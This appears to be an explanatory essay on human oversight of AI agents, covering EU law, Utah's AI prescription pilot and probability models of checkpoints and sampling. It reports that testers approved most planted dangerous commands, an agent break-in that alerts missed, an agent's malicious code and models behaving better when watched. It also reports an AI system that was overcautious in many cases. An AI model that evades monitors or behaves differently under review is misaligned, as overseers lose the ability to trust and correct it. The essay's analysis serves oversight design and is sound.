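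The retailer tells the agent beforehand which qualifications matter and which facts it must ignore, then inspects the record every month. In a month with 21 working days, the agent decides 168,000 cases before the first inspection. If nobody can override a result or stop the agent in the meantime, the arrangement seems to fail Article 14(4)(d) and (e). The retailer would have a better case if it also had a trained person on call, alerts for unusual rejection rates, a stop button and a way for applicants to complain.

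Scholars differ over how directly an overseer must be involved. Gardhouse and colleagues hold that meaningful oversight requires people who can monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary, which would rule out relying on monthly inspections. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition that includes reversing faulty decisions and adjusting a system's settings to improve its results. Baum and Laux take a position in between, counting rules and later audits as ways of being on the loop but reserving the term "human oversight" for a person who is prepared and able to monitor the system and intervene, and so substantially reduce the risks.

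The wording partly supports each view. A system is still "in use" when an inspector examines it at the end of the month, which favours the broader view. But overseers must also be able to override the output "in any particular situation", which is hard when the applicant was rejected three weeks ago. The second phrase seems more important for hiring, where each mistake affects a different person. If a system's errors are small and easy to correct, a monthly inspection might be enough, because the law requires proportionate measures.

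No court can have settled this yet, because the duties haven't taken effect. Regulators have started to offer help, including a guideline on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, and European technical standards should add more detail. But Baum and Laux point out that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough" against which to test an overseer, and better drafting won't solve that problem.

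### Decisions made "solely" by a machine

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to the retailer. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when the person explicitly consents, but they can still demand that a human intervene.

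Baum and Laux observe that the word "solely" naturally suggests a gate, because a decision that requires a person's contribution is no longer solely automated. On that reading, a recruiter who approves everything without reading it might seem enough, even though a prepared overseer with only a veto could protect applicants better. The retailer has to comply with both laws.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made Article 22 harder to avoid in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to meet their payments. SCHUFA calculated the score, and a bank decided whether to lend. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), which answered questions from a court in Wiesbaden, held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding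 that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. The law firm TLT explains that SCHUFA would otherwise not have had to tell people how it worked out their scores, and the bank didn't have that information. Another law firm, Bristows, notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

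If the retailer bought its applicant rankings from another company and followed them in almost every case, the ranking itself could count as the decision, even with a recruiter's name on the rejection. The ruling applies less clearly if the retailer runs the agent itself, because the same company then holds the information and is responsible for the refusal. The dispute would then be about whether the recruiter had really decided anything, which a high approval rate alone wouldn't settle.

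The two laws can therefore lead to different results for the same arrangement:

| Arrangement | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard, with messages sent at once | Could comply with a working override and stop | Needs an exception, because the agent alone decides most cases |
| Daily batch that waits for sign-off | Most likely to comply, if the review can catch errors | Probably doesn't apply if recruiters really decide, but may apply if they approve results unread |
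| Rules and a monthly inspection | Doubtful unless somebody can intervene in between | Needs an exception |

The dashboard could be good oversight under the AI Act and still be unlawful under the GDPR. A batch review that satisfies Article 22 of the GDPR because recruiters genuinely decide the cases they see could still fail Article 14 of the AI Act if the recruiters had no way to detect discrimination across the whole batch.

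### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks laws like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world and argued that they assume, without testing it, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argued that the evidence is against this assumption. In his view, requiring a human overseer then legitimises flawed systems, because an agency can point to the overseer instead of showing that the system is fit for use.

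Sterz and colleagues summarize the evidence. Studies have not shown that people and AI systems reliably make better decisions together than either would alone. People sometimes rely on a system too much and miss its errors, and sometimes trust it too little and override correct results. Training and confidence scores, two common remedies, have helped inconsistently. In an earlier experiment, which Baum and Laux cite, Green and Yiling Chen found that showing people an algorithm's risk assessments could make their own decisions worse and less fair, even though those people had the final say. Working conditions add to the problem. Green said in 2025 that overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review, as quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*

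Later evidence has mostly supported Green. Anthropic's professional testers approved about 86 percent of the planted dangerous commands, even though they had a gate and no time limit. But Green argues against requiring oversight without evidence that it works, and his argument doesn't show that people can never provide effective oversight. He proposes *institutional oversight*, in which an agency must first justify using an algorithm and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public then reviews that case before the agency may adopt the system.

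Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is more mixed than Green suggests. They cite studies in which operators did catch automated systems' errors, and research on which conditions help. They propose that an overseer is effective if four conditions hold:

- The person can change the system or its effects.
- The person knows enough about the situation, including what to do.
- The person is in control of their own actions, and can stay attentive.
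- The person wants to reduce the risk.

The third condition is important because Article 14 doesn't mention it directly. The retailer's recruiter might meet the first two conditions but fail the third after a dull hour at the dashboard. These conditions clarify what a company has to achieve, but they don't show that real overseers achieve it, so the evidence Green demands is still needed.

A more concrete answer is to give people only the decisions they are good at. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that produce a set of possible answers, built to include the correct one with a chosen probability. The system acts alone if the set contains one answer, and a person chooses if it contains several. On certain tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate.

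If the retailer's agent were unsure about 100 of its 1,000 applications an hour, between three and four recruiters could read those properly. But the method needs correct answers to calibrate against, and hiring has no obvious source of them. If the retailer used its past hiring decisions and those were biased, the agent could be confidently wrong about the applicants who need a human reader.

Baum and Laux suggest adding layers of oversight, so that someone independent of the front-line reviewer examines overall patterns and compliance. This helps with a conflict of interest that Green's critics could easily overlook. A recruiter whose approval is needed to finish the day's work is part of the process they are meant to oversee, so they have a reason to keep the work moving, as did the code reviewers whose company counted merged pull requests.

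The retailer could test its arrangement by planting wrongly rejected applications in a batch, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands. Article 14 doesn't expressly require such a test, which is probably its most serious omission.

### Singapore's approach to agents

Singapore has chosen guidance written for AI agents instead of a law written before they became common. The framework from its Infocomm Media Development Authority advises organisations to require human approval at important checkpoints. It lists four kinds of trigger: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits set by the user.

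A consensus document from an expert meeting in Singapore in May 2026 takes a similar approach. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. Its tenth principle for managing agents, on human oversight, assumes that people can't approve every action in a long task. It accepts approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight, and advises organisations to combine them according to the risk, sensitivity and reversibility of each action.

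For the retailer, this would mean supervising different actions in different ways. The agent could sort applications and send invitations under monitoring, because an unnecessary interview wastes only an hour or two. Rejections could wait for the daily batch. Deleting an applicant's file would need approval, because nobody could undo it. Article 14 would allow this combination, since it also ties oversight to risk and context, but it contains much less guidance on how to supervise each action.

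AI-assisted oversight is harder to fit into the European rules. Article 14 refers to oversight by "natural persons", so a classifier like the one in Claude Code could help a recruiter find suspicious rejections but couldn't be the overseer. The experts in Singapore themselves warned that when AI supervises AI, people may struggle to verify the supervision.

They also recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That is sensible if the record measures reliability. But if the retailer drops the daily batch because recruiters have overturned fewer and fewer rejections, the decline may only mean that recruiters are paying less attention. Even a record that does show reliability for warehouse jobs would be weak evidence of how the agent will treat applicants for management posts.

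Singapore's framework and the experts' principles are voluntary and draw largely on what companies already do, so their agreement is weak evidence that the practices work. In the EU, by contrast, a retailer that starts using a new hiring agent from December 2027 will have to be able to name a trained person with the authority to overrule it.

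## What the checkpoints caught, what they missed and why

The table compares the cases. The secretary agent and the hiring agent are invented examples, so their results are calculated rather than observed.

| Case | Design | If the person does nothing | Intervention window | What the person saw | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, Tornado | Gate on the shot (probably) | No shot | About a minute, or under 10 seconds | A missile symbol | Nothing | A friendly aircraft |
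| Patriot, F/A-18 | Gate on the launchers, then a veto | The battery fires | A few seconds | A missile symbol | Nothing near Karbala; a battery further south held fire | A friendly aircraft |
| Knight Capital | Staff watching, with no limit that could block orders | Trading continues | 45 minutes | A growing position, without its limit | The position, but not its cause | A fault that cost $460 million |
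| Uber in Tempe | Constant watching | The car drives on | 2 to 4 seconds | Her phone | Nothing | A pedestrian |
| Waymo | The car asks for help | The car waits | Until the waiting car blocks others | The car's question | Situations the software finds doubtful | Dangers the software doesn't recognize |
| Claude Code, manual mode | Gate on commands | The agent waits | No limit | One command | 13.6% of planted commands | 86.4% |
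| Claude Code, auto mode | Classifier, plus the user's veto | The agent carries on | Often under a second | Whatever the user chose to watch | 89% of the same commands, all by the classifier | 11% |
| Merge review | Gate on finished code | No merge | Days | The finished change | Mythos 5's malicious code | Anything the agent did outside the change |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Alerts | The runs continue | 46 days from first sighting to break-in | Scanning, internet access, a message board | Unusual activity, eight days after the break-in began | The break-in |
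| Frontier release | Sign-off | No release | As long as the company will wait | Test results | GPT-6.1 Astra | Harm before release |
| Secretary agent | Rules, then inspection | The agent carries on | Until the next inspection | Refusals by type of person | The unfair pattern | Up to 15 students, turned away first |
| Hiring agent under Article 14 | Dashboard with a veto and a stop button | Messages go out | Almost none for each message | Totals, and 30 of 1,000 applications an hour | A 5% error rate, with a 79% chance in the first hour | Most single errors |

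More time did not reliably help. OpenAI's staff had weeks and let the tests continue, while the open-source maintainer only had to leave the code unmerged. Both gates and vetoes sometimes failed. The people who caught something usually had evidence other than the system's own account, such as the code or the flight data. But most of these cases became known because something went wrong, so we can't use the table to estimate how often each design fails.

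### Four things that have to go right

A checkpoint prevents harm only if all of these are true:

- The fault is in what the reviewer looks at.
- The reviewer recognizes it.
- It is not too late to prevent or undo the harm.
- The reviewer can act, and does.

The chance of preventing the harm is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

P(prevented) = P(in view) × P(recognized, if in view) × P(not too late, if recognized) × P(acts, if not too late).

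Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, and a clerk checks the list of payments every evening. Over a year the agent receives 1,000 false invoices. With invented figures:

| Step | Chance of success | False invoices still on course to be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The payment is on the clerk's list | 95% | 950 |
| The clerk recognizes it as false | 90% | 855 |
| The bank can still recall the money | 20% | 171 |
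| The clerk asks the bank to recall it | 95% | 162 |

Three of the four steps work well, yet the company stops only 16 percent of the false payments. Training the clerk to recognize every false invoice would raise that to 18 percent. Holding payments until the next morning, so that the company could cancel 95 percent of them, would raise it to 77 percent with no change in the clerk's skill.

Extra effort on a step that already works helps very little, and people often put it there because that step is the easiest to see. Telling people to be more careful is meant to help them recognize problems, but it could not have helped Knight's staff read a limit that their screen didn't show.

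The factors also depend on one another. A clerk who spends longer on each invoice will recognize more false ones, but more of the money will have gone by then. So it would be a mistake to measure each step in a separate study, on different faults, and multiply the averages.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Maurice Chiodo and colleagues describe an emergency response that failed at several points. When Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris caught fire in April 2019, the alarm system detected the fire, so a better smoke detector would have made no difference. The system's message gave no exact location, and the guard who went to look climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee on duty, who was on his third day in the job, rang his manager instead of the fire brigade and couldn't reach him. The brigade got its first call more than 30 minutes after the alarm.

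The last step, acting, is easy to take for granted. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. They also found that researchers have often tested agents' ability to recover from mistakes only in environments that can be reset. For example, a team that practises undoing an agent's changes to a copy of a database learns little about reversing the effects of an e-mail the agent has already sent.

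### How much a sample finds

Reviewers who can't read everything often read a random sample. If they read a share *s* of the actions, and *n* actions are faulty, the chance that they read at least one faulty action is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. With a 2 percent sample and ten faulty actions, the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent.

| Share of actions reviewed | Chance of reading at least one of ten faults | Faults read on average |
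|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 65% | 1 |
| 26% | 95% | 2.6 |

These figures are the chances that the sample contains a fault. If the reviewer recognizes only half of the faults they read, the 2 percent sample has a 10 percent chance of exposing one. Even if the reviewer catches one, the other nine may already have done harm. Sampling can show that a system has a problem, but it is a poor way to stop any particular mistake.

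The formula also assumes that reviewers pick each action independently. If they read whole sessions instead, and all ten faults are in one session, a 2 percent sample has only a 2 percent chance of including them.

A sample with no errors is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose doctors review 250 decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1.2 percent, this would still happen about 5 percent of the time (0.988²⁵⁰), so at the usual 95 percent confidence level the doctors can rule out only error rates above about 1.2 percent. On 100,000 decisions a year, that rate would mean 1,200 errors. The highest rate the doctors can't rule out is roughly three divided by the number of cases (the *rule of three*), so ruling out rates above 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 cases with no errors.

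That assumes they recognize every error. If they miss half, the true rate could be about 2.4 percent.

### Utah's first 250 patients

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. It covers 192 drugs but can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances. Doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

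The written terms are looser. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which carries electronic signatures from October 2025, sets the figure at 250 patients in total. The press version, 250 for each drug class, would have meant 2,250 reviews across the nine classes on the drug list.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Type of oversight |
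|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Gate |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Review, with a chance to correct |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10% of renewals each month | Sampling |

The system must also pass complex cases to a doctor in every phase, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for an immediate suspension. The state refused, mainly because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a good reason in April, but it will no longer hold once phase two begins, because a doctor will not approve every renewal.

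About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the others, which then went to a second doctor. At least one doctor approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals.

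If those rates held in phase two, and each of the 1,000 patients made one request, the system would issue 720 renewals. A first doctor would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would satisfy neither doctor. The doctors would be just as good at spotting these renewals, but would have less time to prevent any harm because the renewals would already be at the pharmacy.

The harm may well be small. Utah's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* status page says that, about three months in, nobody had reported a serious safety incident and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate" risk. An agreement rate much above 91 percent may also be unrealistic, because doctors disagree among themselves. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with one another.

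But the doctors could agree with the system and still be wrong, because they judged each renewal on the information it had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a kidney problem, both could miss it. In a May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, and the state's slides later listed better record requirements among the pilot's improvements. Health records can reveal errors that more reviews of the same answers could not.

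The agreement lists how often doctors agree with the system as a benchmark for moving between phases, but sets no figure for it. The Utah Department of Commerce does set figures for a second pilot, in which a company called Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. It requires more than 98 percent agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000. Legion could pass the first stage with four disagreements, and by the same 95 percent standard, the true rate of disagreement could then be as high as 3.6 percent. After nine disagreements in the next 1,000, it could be as high as about 1.6 percent.

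### When conditions or conduct change later

These limits apply only to cases like the ones the doctors reviewed. Five of Utah's 192 drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots, where a mistake can cause serious bleeding or a stroke. If 250 patients each renewed one drug, spread evenly over the list, only six or seven of the renewals would be for a drug in that class. Seven cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 35 percent. The terms as the press reported them, with 250 reviews in each class, would have dealt with this problem.

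Doctronic also expects to change the system. Doctors judged that it had been overcautious in 31 percent of the cases it passed to them, and one of the founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The added renewals would be borderline cases, which the system was not approving during the early review. The company also hopes to add drugs such as injectable diabetes medicines. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, calls such changes "scope creep". TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports her warning that a vendor may make significant changes after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

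Patients' behavior may also change. The state describes a security test that found possible weaknesses when people tried to trick the system. Someone who wants a drug they shouldn't have will have more reason to try this once no doctor reads the request first.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 10 percent chance that a system is faulty, and that doctors would catch every error. If a faulty system makes errors in 5 percent of cases from the start, the chance that it gets through 250 reviews without one is about 1 in 370,000, so a clean record practically rules the fault out. But if the errors begin only after the reviews end, the record will be clean whether or not the system is faulty, and the chance of a fault is still 10 percent.

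A software update or a new group of patients is enough to cause this, without any deception. An AI agent might also recognize when people are checking its work and behave better then, as models sometimes do in tests. In either case, the remedy is to keep some random reviews going without announcing which cases they cover, and to restart the count after an important change. Utah's third phase includes such reviews. Restarting the count would take little work, because doctors would need to approve only the newly added drugs beforehand.

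Outsiders also need to see the results. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticized the pilot for not planning an independent evaluation. The state has since started one.

### How often to look

If reviewers look at regular intervals, the most harm a fault can do before a review is:

exposure = rate of harm × time between reviews.

This is the worst case, in which the fault begins just after a review. A fault that begins at a random moment will do about half as much. Either way, a system that works ten times as fast needs reviews ten times as often to keep exposure the same.

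People also need time to respond once they look. Suppose a faulty payment agent loses $1,000 an hour, its owner can tolerate a loss of $24,000, and staff take an hour to understand the problem and stop the agent:

| Speed | Loss per hour | Longest gap with an instant response | Longest gap with a one-hour response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $1,000 | 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 10 times faster | $10,000 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 1 hour 24 minutes |
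| 100 times faster | $100,000 | 14 minutes | None is short enough |

At the highest speeds, even someone watching the screen constantly could respond too late. The owner has to reduce the rate of harm instead, for example by cutting the agent's maximum payment by 99%, or by having a program halt the agent at a set loss. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, far too fast for more frequent checks to have been enough.

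When a system speeds up, reviewers also read a smaller share of its actions. If a team reads 20 percent of an agent's actions and the agent becomes ten times faster, the team can read only 2 percent. Its chance of reading at least one of the first ten faults falls from 89 to 18 percent. The team will probably still find a fault after about the same number of hours, but the agent will have made ten times as many faults by then.

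### One sign-off or many consultations

A company can ask a person for one decision at the end of a task or consult them throughout. To compare these approaches, Chiodo and colleagues borrow the *oracle machine* from the theory of computation, a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the "oracle") a question and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person. A question is *real* if different answers can lead to different outputs, and merely halting the program doesn't count as an output.

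| Arrangement | Real questions | Example: planning a journey | Mathematical counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None, so the person can only stop the program | Take the suggested route or ignore it | A function the program computes alone |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the result | Choose between the fastest route and the cheapest | Many-one reduction |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed maximum | Say "I want to visit my sibling", then answer questions about dates and luggage | Turing reduction |

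A *reduction* solves one problem using answers to another. In a many-one reduction, the program asks a single question and the answer is final. A Turing reduction lets it ask any number of questions, with computation between them, so it can solve more problems with the same oracle (the source of the answers). Chiodo and colleagues conclude that involved interaction makes the best use of a given person. In the journey example, the program might learn enough to suggest a train, which would not be on a list of driving routes.

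The mathematics doesn't account for how people think, as the paper acknowledges. A fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is computationally equivalent to one choice from 1,048,576 options (2²⁰), but a person who can easily answer the questions can't compare a million options.

The categories also measure how much a person shapes the result, not how much harm they prevent. OpenAI's leaders could either approve or stop GPT-6.1 Astra, so their sign-off was trivial monitoring under these definitions, yet it worked. Manual mode in Claude Code looks like involved interaction because the agent tries another approach after a refusal, but Anthropic's testers still let most of the dangerous commands through. Chiodo and colleagues note that the power to stop a system can be crucial for safety.

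Repeated consultation can make up for weak individual reviews, but only if each review has an independent chance of catching the fault. Suppose a fault is visible throughout a task, and a careful reviewer at the end has an 80 percent chance of catching it. Ten independent quick consultations with a 15 percent chance each would do equally well (1 − 0.85¹⁰ is about 80 percent). But if the person overlooks the fault for the same reason every time, for example because they don't know what the command does, the chance after ten consultations is still 15 percent.

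Consultation has a clearer advantage when an early choice shapes everything after it or when a step is irreversible. A sign-off suits finished work that nobody has used yet, such as a pull request, and makes it easy to name who approved the result. After a long consultation, it may be impossible to work out which answer caused a failure, a trade-off that Chiodo and colleagues consider unavoidable.

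### Which designs cover one another's gaps

Like the second person who confirms a face match under Article 14, a second checkpoint is worth most when it fails for a different reason from the first. The checkpoints in these combinations do:

| Combination | How they fit together |
|---|---|
| Automatic limit and regular inspection | The limit stops a fast loss at once, and the inspection finds slow harm that stays below it |
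| Approval of irreversible actions and a breakdown of totals | Approval can stop one serious act, and the breakdown exposes a pattern among acts that look harmless |
| Sandbox and alerts | The sandbox contains actions that the monitor misjudges, and the alerts reveal attempts to get out |
| Merge review and a log of the agent's actions | The review judges the finished code, and the log covers what the agent did elsewhere |

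*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly suggests that agents may need review after the fact, intervention during an action and continuous monitoring of the whole system. It also proposes a way to reduce the delay that gates cause. Software can track which of an agent's planned actions depend on one another, hold the one that needs approval and let the unrelated ones continue. A payment agent could then wait for approval of one large invoice while it kept paying the small ones.

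In other combinations, the second safeguard mostly repeats the first. A person who approves a plan and then each command will still miss a danger hidden in a file that neither the plan nor the command shows. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and an investigator who later reads the transcript both depend on what the agent wrote. A government that reruns a company's own tests inherits any weakness in them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point about much larger disasters in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They want separate evidence for each barrier and a search for weaknesses that several barriers share.

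The only reliable way to find a shared weakness is to test both checkpoints with the same faults, as Anthropic did with its planted commands. Utah could use actors to play patients who leave out an illness that makes the drug unsafe. If the AI and the doctor both approved the renewal, a second doctor reading the same answers would probably approve it too, and the state would do better to spend money on access to the patient's record than on a second doctor.
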